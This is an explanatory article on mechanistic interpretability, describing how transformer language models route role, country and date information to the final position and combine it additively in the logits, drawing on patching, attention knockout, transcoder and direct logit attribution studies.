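# How the later layers of language models combine earlier features into an answer

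## Layers, features and the problem of combining them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the numbers inside such a network to work out how it produces those scores. One of the field's harder problems is explaining what the later layers do with information extracted by earlier layers when a prompt's answer must meet several conditions at once.

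The correct continuation of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2014 was" is Barack Obama. Identifying him takes all three constraints in the prompt: the role (president), the country (the United States) and the date (2014). Without the date, the answer could also be George Washington. Without the country, it could be François Hollande, who was president of France that year, and without the role, it could be Joe Biden, who was vice-president. The prompt is an illustration and does not come from a published experiment.

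### From prompt to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. It first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. At this stage the vector for "was", the last token, holds general information about the word but nothing about presidents or 2014. The model makes its prediction from this final position, so all the information the answer depends on has to get there.

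Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 blocks. The residual stream links the blocks. It is a running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection (a matrix multiplication), and layers affect one another only through the stream.

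Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of many heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's content the head copies. At "was", a head whose query matches the key at "2014" could copy information about the year. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a head can draw on earlier tokens only at its own depth in the network. If the model computes something about 2014 at that token's position in layer 20, a head in layer 10 cannot copy it.

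An MLP layer processes each position separately. It maps its input to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, then projects the result back down and adds it to the stream. Textbooks often use ReLU as the function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The nonlinear step is very important for combining constraints because it allows a neuron to stay inactive when only one of two inputs is present and become active when both are.

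After the last block, the model compares the vector at the final position with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and writing e for the embedding, a for the attention outputs and m for the MLP outputs over n blocks, the final vector is

x = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

and the score for a candidate word w is the dot product of x with that word's stored vector u:

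logit(w) = u(w) · x

These scores are the logits. A final function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logit for "Obama" is 3 higher than the logit for "Bush", "Obama" is about 20 times as likely (e³ ≈ 20).

In practice, the first token of the answer might well be "Barack", which makes the surname easy to predict. Elhage and colleagues use this pair as an example of a two-word pattern that the direct route from embedding to logits, which bypasses every layer, can help supply. Identifying the right man is the hard part. For simplicity, "Obama" can stand for the whole answer.

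### Features, and why neurons make poor units

The sum above describes the computation exactly, but it is hard to interpret because each term is a vector of thousands of numbers. Researchers therefore try to break these vectors into features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations that is active for a recognisable kind of input or output. The working hypothesis is that a layer's state is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction and each f is how strongly that feature is active.

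The best-known case, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss at length, is a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and co-workers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active for mentions of the bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. This showed that the feature affected the model's output and did not merely correlate with the topic.

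A general definition of a feature is harder to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which allows arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network has learned but people have not discovered. They loosely adopted the third, which counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a separate neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

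A network's individual neurons are often poor units for analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. If such a neuron were active on the presidential prompt, a researcher would learn almost nothing about where the model handles the date. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 links.

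The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small network with five features and only two dimensions to store them in. After training, the network stored only the two most important features if the features were active most of the time, but all five, arranged as a pentagon, if each was absent 90% of the time. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. The nonlinear step can filter out interference of that size if few features are active at once. Larger spaces can hold many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

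Many summaries are too certain about how much of the polysemanticity in real neurons comes from superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that rotating a set of perpendicular features also produces polysemantic neurons, and that no one has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Under either explanation, single neurons are the wrong units in which to look for features.

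One tool for finding better units is a sparse autoencoder, a second, much wider network trained to reproduce a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions. A penalty or limit keeps most of the dictionary inactive on any given input. Researchers then read the texts on which a unit is most active and give it a label. A transcoder also keeps few units active at once, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace that step of the model's computation. This makes it easier to follow how one feature leads to another than with an autoencoder, which describes a state of the model.

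Neither is a perfect copy. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with transcoder features. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy cases by including only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Good scores on the usual evaluations don't prove that a copy is faithful either, since Shi and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of those evaluations.

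A sparsity penalty increases with each active unit. Shi and colleagues explain that one unit for a conjunction therefore incurs a smaller penalty than two units for its parts. Training favours a single "US president" unit over separate units for "United States" and "president", whether or not the model itself joins the two, so a unit that looks like a combination could be an artefact of the tool.

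### Parts assembled into wholes

Researchers' expectations of language models came largely from image networks. They expected each neuron to build on the ones before it, so that simple parts in early layers become complex objects in later ones. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) call this "the original narrative of deep learning" in *Thread*, a collection of articles on image networks.

The car detector that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 fits this account well. It is a neuron in a middle-to-late layer that responds to cars. Its input weights favour windows in the upper part of the image patch it covers and wheels in the lower part. A web summary of their essay, *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, lists the car body as a third feature. A wheel in the wrong place counts for less, so the neuron depends on how the parts are arranged as well as on whether they are present.

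Two other findings from the same network complicate the account. One layer further on, the network no longer has a pure car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Some late neurons are also less specific than their inputs, the opposite of what assembling parts produces. InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways for three layers, after which certain neurons respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

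### What the residual stream changes

In InceptionV1, a neuron gets its inputs from the layer just before it, so a complex detector has to sit above its parts. The residual stream removes this restriction. Layer 3's output is still in the stream at layer 30 unless something in between has cancelled it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. Multiplying layer 3's output weights by layer 30's input weights gives a matrix that measures how far layer 30 picks up what layer 3 wrote. Every pair of layers has such a matrix, and Elhage and colleagues call these matrices virtual weights. *Talking Heads* gives evidence that trained models use these connections. In the two language models it covers, features sit in small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there.

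A feature's layer is therefore a poor guide to its complexity. A feature in layer 60 may respond only to a single word of the prompt. Early layers also contribute directly to the logits, because the final vector is the sum of all the layers' outputs. On the presidential prompt, one layer might raise the scores of presidents, another those of American politicians and a third those of people in office in 2014. Obama could then have the highest total score even if no unit in the model represents the combination of all three.

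Beckmann and Queloz argue that MLP layers recall facts as well as combining features, a role the assembly account leaves out. Once "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" have together activated a feature for the bridge, the layer's output weights can add "in San Francisco" to the stream. They also suggest that a "year 1900" feature could suppress the link to San Francisco, since the bridge did not yet exist. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this form of date-dependent recall, so the third constraint in the running example had a plausible mechanism but no direct evidence.

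### Pooling, detecting combinations, promoting words

A late feature might respond to any of several alternatives, such as "president of the United States", "commander-in-chief" or "POTUS". It might detect a combination, becoming active only when "president" and "United States" occur together. Or it might mainly promote a word, for example by raising the logit of "Obama".

Pooling and detecting combinations use fairly similar machinery. A unit might, for example, add two inputs, each either 0 or 1, subtract a threshold, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

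| Inputs present | Sum | Output with threshold 0.5 | Output with threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the lower threshold, the unit pools its inputs, meaning that either one can activate it, while with the higher threshold it detects their combination and needs both. Both versions are active on a prompt that contains both inputs, so a researcher cannot tell them apart using only complete prompts such as "The president of the United States in 2014 was" and needs prompts with one input missing.

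A single feature can both promote a word and detect a combination of inputs, because promoting a word describes only the feature's effect on the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found a group of features, which they labelled "say Austin", that gets input from features for Texas and from features that promote capitals in general. The label describes only the group's effect on the output, so the group may need both inputs or may just be more active with two than with one. They estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

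An adequate explanation of how the model answers the presidential prompt would have to trace how the role, the country and the date each reach the position of "was", and by which layer. It would also have to distinguish features that require two or three of these together from separate contributions that add up in the logits. Labels like "say Obama" are guesses until someone suppresses the feature in the original model and the output changes as predicted. The name may also be the top prediction well before the last layers, with those layers mostly increasing its margin over the alternatives.

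## How entity, relation and date information reaches the final position

Researchers trace how information such as a role, a country or a year reaches the final position by altering a model's internal state partway through a run and recording how the answer changes. Papers on factual recall usually divide a fact into a subject (the United States), a relation (who its president is) and an answer. Some call the subject the entity.

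### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. The two runs use prompts that differ in a known way, such as "The president of the United States in 2014 was" and the same prompt with 2004, for which the answer is George W. Bush. In this example, the 2014 prompt is the donor and the 2004 prompt is the receiver.

The researcher runs the model on the donor prompt and saves the vector at every position after every layer. They then run it on the receiver prompt and, at a chosen layer, replace the vector at one position, such as "was", with the one saved from the same position and layer of the donor run. The remaining layers run as normal. If the model now answers "Obama", the copied vector carried the information about the year that the later layers use to answer. Repeating this for each layer and position shows where that information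 is at each depth.

Counting changed answers misses partial shifts. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, use a recovery score that registers them. In the presidential example, it would start from the difference between two logits, LD = logit(Obama) − logit(Bush), and compare three runs:

R = (LD after the intervention − LD in the receiver) / (LD in the donor − LD in the receiver)

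Suppose, with invented numbers, that LD is 4 in the donor run, −2 in the receiver run and 1 after a patch. Then R = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch has moved LD halfway from its value in the receiver run (Bush) to its value in the donor run (Obama).

An older version of the method needs only one prompt. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes the correct answer less likely. They then restore a single internal state to the value it had without the noise. The state's indirect effect is the probability of the correct answer after this restoration minus its probability with the noise alone. If noise lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.3.

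Failed patches are harder to interpret than successful ones. A patch at "was" in layer 5 may have no effect because the year information is still at the year's own token, and heads in layer 15 will copy the receiver's year from there. In late layers, a patch at the year's token may fail because heads have already copied the year information to the final position.

### The three-step account

Most later work starts from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". It describes recall in three steps. First, early MLP layers add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation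 then moves to the final position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's position.

Attention knockout experiments suggest that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject. Attention knockout prevents one position from copying anything from another by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the resulting weights zero. The researchers blocked attention over several neighbouring layers at once because information blocked in one layer could otherwise get through in the next. Blocking the final position's access to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and this drop came at earlier layers. The order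 was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

To test for enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector at each layer into word scores, as if it were the model's final vector. They counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of top words found in the passages rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

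In the last step, the eventual answer was the top-scoring word in at least one attention layer's output to the final position for 68% of prompts in GPT-2 XL. In these cases the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, which suggests that attention selected it from among many other facts. The answer was also the top-scoring word in an MLP layer's output for 31% of prompts, some of which overlapped with the attention cases.

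The first step may depend on the model. Choe and colleagues found large effects for early MLP layers at the subject's last token in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models the largest effects came from early attention layers. However, when they cut out those attention layers by a second method, the effect hardly changed. They attribute this to the method failing to suppress attention fully. A third test, which set the layers' outputs to zero, was consistent with the first.

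*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) provides independent support for the second step. Popovič and Färber trained linear classifiers to tell five relations apart using the outputs of attention heads at the position just before the answer. Accuracy was about 90% in all four models. It fell to about 65% when the classifiers received only what the heads had copied from the subject's last token, so other words supply much of the information about the relation. However, a classifier can detect information that the model never uses.

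### The relation takes effect before the entity

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026), a workshop paper, used patching to measure the depth at which each kind of information starts to control the answer from the final position. Its eight families of prompts ask for a country's capital, a country's official language, an element's chemical symbol, or a word's past tense, present participle, plural, opposite or comparative. The "entity" is whatever the relation applies to, so it can be a verb as well as a country.

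In the relation-transfer test, the donor and receiver prompts share an entity but differ in relation. The receiver might be "The capital of France is" and the donor "The official language of France is". The patch succeeds if the model then completes the receiver with "French". In the entity-transfer test, the relation stays the same and the donor is about Japan, so the patch succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo". Agarwal tested every second layer and defined onset as the first tested layer where the success rate passed 40% and stayed above 40% at the next tested layer.

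| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 44% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 31% |

In Llama-3-8B, a patch at layer 10 can often change what kind of fact the model gives about France, but patches don't reliably change which country the fact is about until layer 20.

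The order is more certain than the size of the gap. The relation came before the entity in every model at all four thresholds Agarwal tried, from 20% to 50%, but at 50% the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers. Entity onset hardly moved with the threshold, while relation onset shifted by up to 10 layers. The relation's control seems to build up gradually, which a single onset layer can't show.

In the relation-transfer test, the donor run also ends in "French", so the patch might carry over a finished answer. As a control, Agarwal used donors that differed in both country and relation, for example patching from "The official language of Japan is" into "The capital of France is". An output of "Japanese" would mean that the patch had copied the donor's answer, while "French" would mean that it had transferred only the request for a language. At the layer where this worked best in each model,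 79–86% of patches produced the equivalent of "French" and at most 11% copied the donor's answer. This is good evidence that the middle-layer vector holds something like "give a language", separate from any particular country.

Agarwal used the same design to test whether the donor's relation or its complete answer has more influence when the two conflict. The relation had more influence in the middle layers, and the complete answer had more in the late layers. In every model, the switch happened within one tested layer of entity onset. Agarwal treats the match between this experiment and the control as converging evidence, but both use the same kind of patch, so their results would almost certainly match anyway.

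Agarwal attributes the late entity onset to delayed routing, because information about the entity is already present at the entity's own token in earlier layers. The evidence comes from patching 83 pairs of prompts at either that token or the final position. In early and middle layers, patching the entity's token, for example by replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "Japan", changed the answer to the one for the new entity ("Tokyo") in 90–100% of cases, while patching the final position worked only about 2% of the time. In late layers, the success rates were 2–4% at the entity's token and 88–97% at the final position.

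Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "Japan" works in the first few layers because it is almost the same as typing "Japan" into the prompt. Its success there doesn't show that the model has already retrieved anything about Tokyo. The sharp drop in success in late layers is more informative because it shows the depth at which the rest of the computation stops depending on the entity's own position. That depth closely matches entity onset in all four models.

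The tests also leave unclear what entity onset marks. When a late patch produces "Tokyo", the copied vector might contain "Japan", or it might already contain "Tokyo". Patches from unrelated prompts suggest that it already contains "Tokyo", because at their peak in the late layers they overwrote the receiver's answer 92–97% of the time. Entity onset may therefore mark the point where the model has already combined the relation and entity into an answer. This is relevant to the dispute over whether the last layers compose anything new.

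In other controls, random vectors almost never produced one of the predicted answers, and patching a run with its own state left at least 99% of answers unchanged. Agarwal also tried steering, which adds a direction to the model's state instead of replacing the state. In middle layers, relation directions produced the intended answer in 62–77% of cases and entity directions in 1–25%. In late layers, relation directions produced it in 41–76% of cases and entity directions in 43–95%. The relation is thus still present in late layers, even though a complete answer overrides it when a patch puts the two in conflict.

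All four models are small, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts are short fill-in-the-blank sentences. The relation comes before the entity in all eight of Agarwal's templates, though Geva and colleagues had found the same sequence with both word orders. Agarwal did not identify the heads that carry entity information to the final position.

### Feature groups for entities and relations

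Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* that most entity features emerge in the first layer and that relation features concentrate in later ones. This seems at first to contradict the order described above.

They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and used a sparse autoencoder at each layer. For each prompt, they kept the five most active features at every token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then discarded features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, since these are usually too generic to interpret. The remaining features formed separate groups, which the paper calls components.

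Zeroing each group showed that only two or three per prompt usually had much effect on the prediction. The researchers then chose by hand which groups represented "China", "capital city" and so on, using the features' labels and the effects of zeroing. For tasks involving words and verbs, they had to merge several groups to represent one concept.

The ablations had specific effects. Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% for a prompt asking for the capital of China. With the China group removed, its top three predictions were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, all capitals of other countries. With the capital group removed instead, it spread its probability over words such as "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12%.

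Deng and colleagues also recombined groups by suppressing those that matched the prompt and amplifying others. When they replaced China with Nigeria and currency with capital, a prompt about China's currency produced "Abuja" with a probability of 70%. Their success rates varied widely between tasks:

| Task | New entity | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
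| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, the model seems to hold the entity and the relation in parts that researchers can swap almost independently. Using only the most influential feature from each group lowered the country figures to 83%, 83% and 75%, so the other features in the group also contribute. This success did not extend to verbs, where attempts to switch a prompt to synonyms, antonyms or the past tense all failed. The researchers suggest that attention heads may handle these relations better than the feature groups do. They also selected the groups by hand from a small set of examples, so an automatic method might achieve lower figures for countries.

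Eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, as did all the groups for words and verbs. The groups for country facts and target languages were mostly in the last quarter to half of the network.

For entities, accounting for position resolves the conflict with Agarwal. Deng and colleagues sorted features by layer, regardless of where in the prompt they were active. A China feature active at the word "China" in layer 1 counts as early, even if nothing about China reaches the final position until much later. Agarwal's patches at the entity's own token also worked from the earliest layers.

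The two studies' results on relations are harder to reconcile. Agarwal's relation onsets fall between 21% and 44% of the way through the network, earlier than most of Deng and colleagues' relation groups. Part of the difference may come from comparing an onset with a centre of mass, since the relation's advantage in Agarwal's competition test peaked later, at 44–72% of depth. The relation groups also appear to promote types of answer, such as city names or Spanish words, and features that do this would lie near the output. Discarding common features could also have removed early relation features that are active on a lot of ordinary text. None of these explanations has direct support yet, because the two studies have no model in common and Deng and colleagues did not separate their features by position.

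### How the year gets in

In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B for features that handle dates. They gave the models questions about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024 and used transcoders to find the features that most influenced each answer. They then kept only the features active at the tokens for the year.

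The researchers distinguish three kinds of features. Common temporal features appeared for every year. In Gemma 2 2B, they lie in layers 4–7 and respond to patterns such as four-digit years or years beginning with "20". Features common to the year appeared consistently for one particular year, from layer 4 onwards. Some of these are also chrono-semantic, the researchers' term for features that link a period to its events or people. One in layer 7, for example, is labelled "coronavirus pandemic".

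Govindan and colleagues found that features for years in general overlap with features for specific years in layers 4–7, and that a feature for the names of politicians and celebrities appears as early as layer 4. They conclude that information about time flows through parallel streams. The overlap counts against a strict hierarchy of layers, in which a model first recognises that a token is a year, then which year it is, and only then what happened in it. It doesn't show that the streams are independent, since a general feature in layer 5 could still feed a year-specific one in layer 6.

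To test whether the common temporal features matter, the researchers suppressed all 31 of them in Gemma 2 2B. The intervention was stronger than ordinary ablation. It replaced each activation n with −2(1 + n), so that a feature active at strength 3 went to −8 instead of 0. They then compared the probability of the correct answer for the named year with that of the answer the model gives when asked who won or held something "recently". The results for 2020 were:

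| Measure | No change | 31 temporal features suppressed | 31 random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "recent" answer minus answer for 2020 | −0.052 | +0.035 | −0.048 |
| Accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.908 | 0.381 | 0.736 |

Removing the temporal features flipped the sign for all five years, but removing random features flipped it for none. Accuracy fell below 0.514, the accuracy on questions about recent events. Some of the lost probability went to answers that were wrong under both readings of the question, so the model was not simply falling back on the recent answer. The model needs the temporal features to use the date properly, but removing them also impairs other processing.

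The evidence from the other two models is much weaker. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing the control features reduced accuracy about as much as suppressing the temporal ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, suppressing the control features reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while suppressing the temporal ones left it at 0.38–0.65. The evidence that the 31 features form a specialised set for dates therefore comes mainly from Gemma 2 2B. In that model, the effect also held when the year came at the end of the question, which is closer to the presidential prompt.

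Amplifying features for a particular year had much less effect than suppressing the general ones. Govindan and colleagues suspect this is partly because their method leaves attention unchanged, and attention determines where information about the year goes next.

Niwa and colleagues traced how date information moves through four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Using attention knockout, they found that information moves from the year to the subject's tokens in the early-to-middle layers, and also directly to the final position from the middle layers onwards. Blocking attention from the relation words to the year made little difference.

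The first route changes the information the model has available about the subject. The researchers patched the vector at the subject's last token between prompts that differed only in the year. This raised the logit of the answer for the donor prompt's year, lowered the logit of the answer for the receiver prompt's year, and left answers for other years almost unchanged. A general "year" shift estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the subject, as if the vector for Ronaldo had become one for Ronaldo in 2010. This supports Beckmann and Queloz's general idea of date-dependent recall but does not test the suppression mechanism they had in mind.

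The year information that arrives by the direct route does not favour any answer. Transferring only this information from one run to another recovered 37–49% of the difference between the two answers, but at most 1% when the researchers froze the MLP outputs at the final position. The preference for the right answer appeared in the upper layers. This is compatible with the early date features of Govindan and colleagues, because they looked at the year's own tokens and this preference forms at the final position.

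For most prompts, both routes contributed to the answer, and their effects were roughly additive. The subject route's share of the combined effect depended on the relation. It was 64–75% for questions about the position a person held, but only 20–46% for questions about sports teams. The questions about positions are the closest match to the presidential example, although their answer is an office and the example's answer is the person who holds it.

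Word order limits how far these results apply to that example. A token can copy only from earlier tokens, so the subject route works only if the year comes before the subject, as it did in all of Niwa and colleagues' prompts. In "The president of the United States in 2014 was", the tokens for "United States" cannot copy the year. The final position can still copy it directly. Alternatively, the token for "2014" could first copy the role and the country from earlier tokens, and the final position could then copy all three from that token.

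## Combining constraints by adding evidence

Once information about the role, the country and the year has reached the final position, a model can combine it most simply by addition, with separate components raising the logits of the candidates that meet each constraint.

### How addition can select one candidate

The softmax exponentiates each logit, and the exponential of a sum is a product. If the three constraints add a, b and c to a candidate's logit, the candidate's weight before the softmax divides by the total is

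exp(a + b + c) = exp(a) × exp(b) × exp(c)

Adding logits multiplies unnormalised probabilities. Adding 2 to a candidate's logit multiplies its unnormalised probability by e² ≈ 7.4, whatever it was before. A candidate that fails one constraint misses that constraint's factor, so the result resembles an intersection of three sets.

Suppose that each constraint a candidate meets adds 2 to its logit, and that there are only four candidates. George W. Bush fails only the date, François Hollande only the country, and John Kerry, who was secretary of state in 2014, only the role. Obama's logit is then 6 and the others' logits are 4, which gives Obama a probability of

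e⁶ / (e⁶ + 3e⁴) = 1 / (1 + 3e⁻²) ≈ 0.71

The table compares this case with two variations. All the numbers are invented, and the percentages are rounded.

| Candidate | Constraints met | 2 logits per constraint | 4 logits per constraint | 2 logits per constraint, plus 3 for Bush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 3 | 71% | 95% | 25% |
| Bush | 2 | 10% | 2% | 68% |
| Hollande | 2 | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Kerry | 2 | 10% | 2% | 3% |

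In the last column, Bush starts with 3 extra logits, perhaps because his name is common in the training text. His total is 7 and Obama's is still 6, so the model gives the wrong answer even though every constraint has added the right amount. A candidate that fails a constraint misses only a fixed number of logits, and a strong prior can make up the difference. The intersection is therefore soft, whereas a strict one would have to set the logit of every candidate that fails a constraint to negative infinity.

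Obama gets a higher probability than Bush only if one constraint adds more to the logit than Bush's prior does. If each constraint adds 4 logits and Bush's prior stays at 3, Obama gets 71% and Bush 26%.

Using only four candidates also makes the task look easier than it is, because every former US president meets two of the constraints. If 30 candidates each met two and all candidates, including Obama, had equal priors, Obama's probability would be only 20% if each constraint added 2 logits, and 65% if each added 4. Addition works best when each contribution is large compared with both the priors and the number of near misses. However large the contributions are, addition can't implement some combinations, such as a rule that holds when exactly one of two conditions is true.

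### Direct logit attribution

To find out whether a model works this way, researchers need to split a logit into the amounts that different components add. Direct logit attribution can do this because the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component.

Before computing the logits, the model rescales the final vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. For a component that writes the vector c at the final position, the contribution to the logit of word w is

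DLA(c, w) = u(w) · c / σ

Here u(w) is the word's stored vector and σ is the size measured in the normal run. The rest of the rescaling step is linear, so researchers can absorb it into the neighbouring weights.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a component's contribution to one word's logit is meaningful only relative to its contributions to other words. Researchers either subtract the average contribution over the vocabulary or compare two candidates. In the second method, a component that adds 2 to the logit of every president's name contributes nothing to the difference between Obama and Bush, even though without it the model might have continued with "a" or "the". *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) criticises earlier work that studied how a model chooses between two names in a sentence by measuring only the difference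 between their logits, which left out how the model determines that a name should come next.

Chughtai and colleagues also extended the method to single source tokens. A head's output at the final position is a weighted sum over the tokens it draws on:

h = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ

Each α is an attention weight, and each v is what the head would copy from that token at full attention. The contribution that comes from token k is therefore

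DLA(h, k, w) = αₖ u(w) · vₖ / σ

Adding these terms over a group of tokens, such as the subject, shows how much of a head's effect comes from that group. On the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", one head in layer 23 of the model studied added about 1.26 to the logit of "Italy". Of this, 0.96 came from the tokens for the Colosseum and 0.30 from the words that express the relation.

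### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Chughtai and colleagues used these methods mainly on Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", and kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. It was usually the top one.

The paper defines two sets of words for each prompt. The set S contains attributes of the subject, whatever the question. For Kobe Bryant, it includes "basketball", "NBA" and "Lakers". The set R contains answers of the right type, whoever the subject is. For a question about which sport someone plays, it includes "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". The correct answer is in both sets.

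The researchers found four mechanisms that raise the logit of the correct answer:

| Mechanism | Where the evidence comes from | What it promotes | Share of the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Subject tokens | Attributes in S | 18% |
| Relation heads | Relation tokens | Many answers in R | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | Answers in both sets, especially the correct one | 27% |
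| MLP layers | Final position | Many answers in R | 30% |

A head counts as a subject head for a relation if, on average, its contribution from the subject's tokens is more than ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens. It counts as a relation head if the reverse is true, and as mixed otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and the boundary of the mixed group is fuzzy.

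Subject heads are often active even when their output is not useful, which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. For example, on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the logit of "basketball". Misfiring helps explain some of the runners-up in the model's predictions. When the prompt asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the model ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Each runner-up met only one of the prompt's two constraints, since Belgium is a country and Paris is connected to the tower.

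This changes the last step of Geva and colleagues' three-step account, where heads use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, and all of them handled facts about countries. Most subject heads copied the same attributes regardless of the question, and other components supplied the evidence about the type of answer.

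The relation heads depended just as little on the subject. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model's performance did not fall on average. The MLP layers' direct contribution also reflected the type of answer more than the specific answer. For the Eiffel Tower, the words they promoted most included "Niger" and the first part of "Burkina Faso", and they did not particularly promote "France".

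Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if it meets three conditions:

- Several components independently make a positive contribution to the correct answer's logit.
- The components differ in the range of words they promote.
- Their contributions reinforce one another on the correct answer, even if some of the components would have ranked another word first.

Requiring different ranges of words excludes a model that simply gains confidence by adding two copies of the same component.

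Their example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. Neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6. The logit for "false" is always 1.5, so the model answers "true" for 12, which scores 2, and "false" for 8 and 9, which score 1 each.

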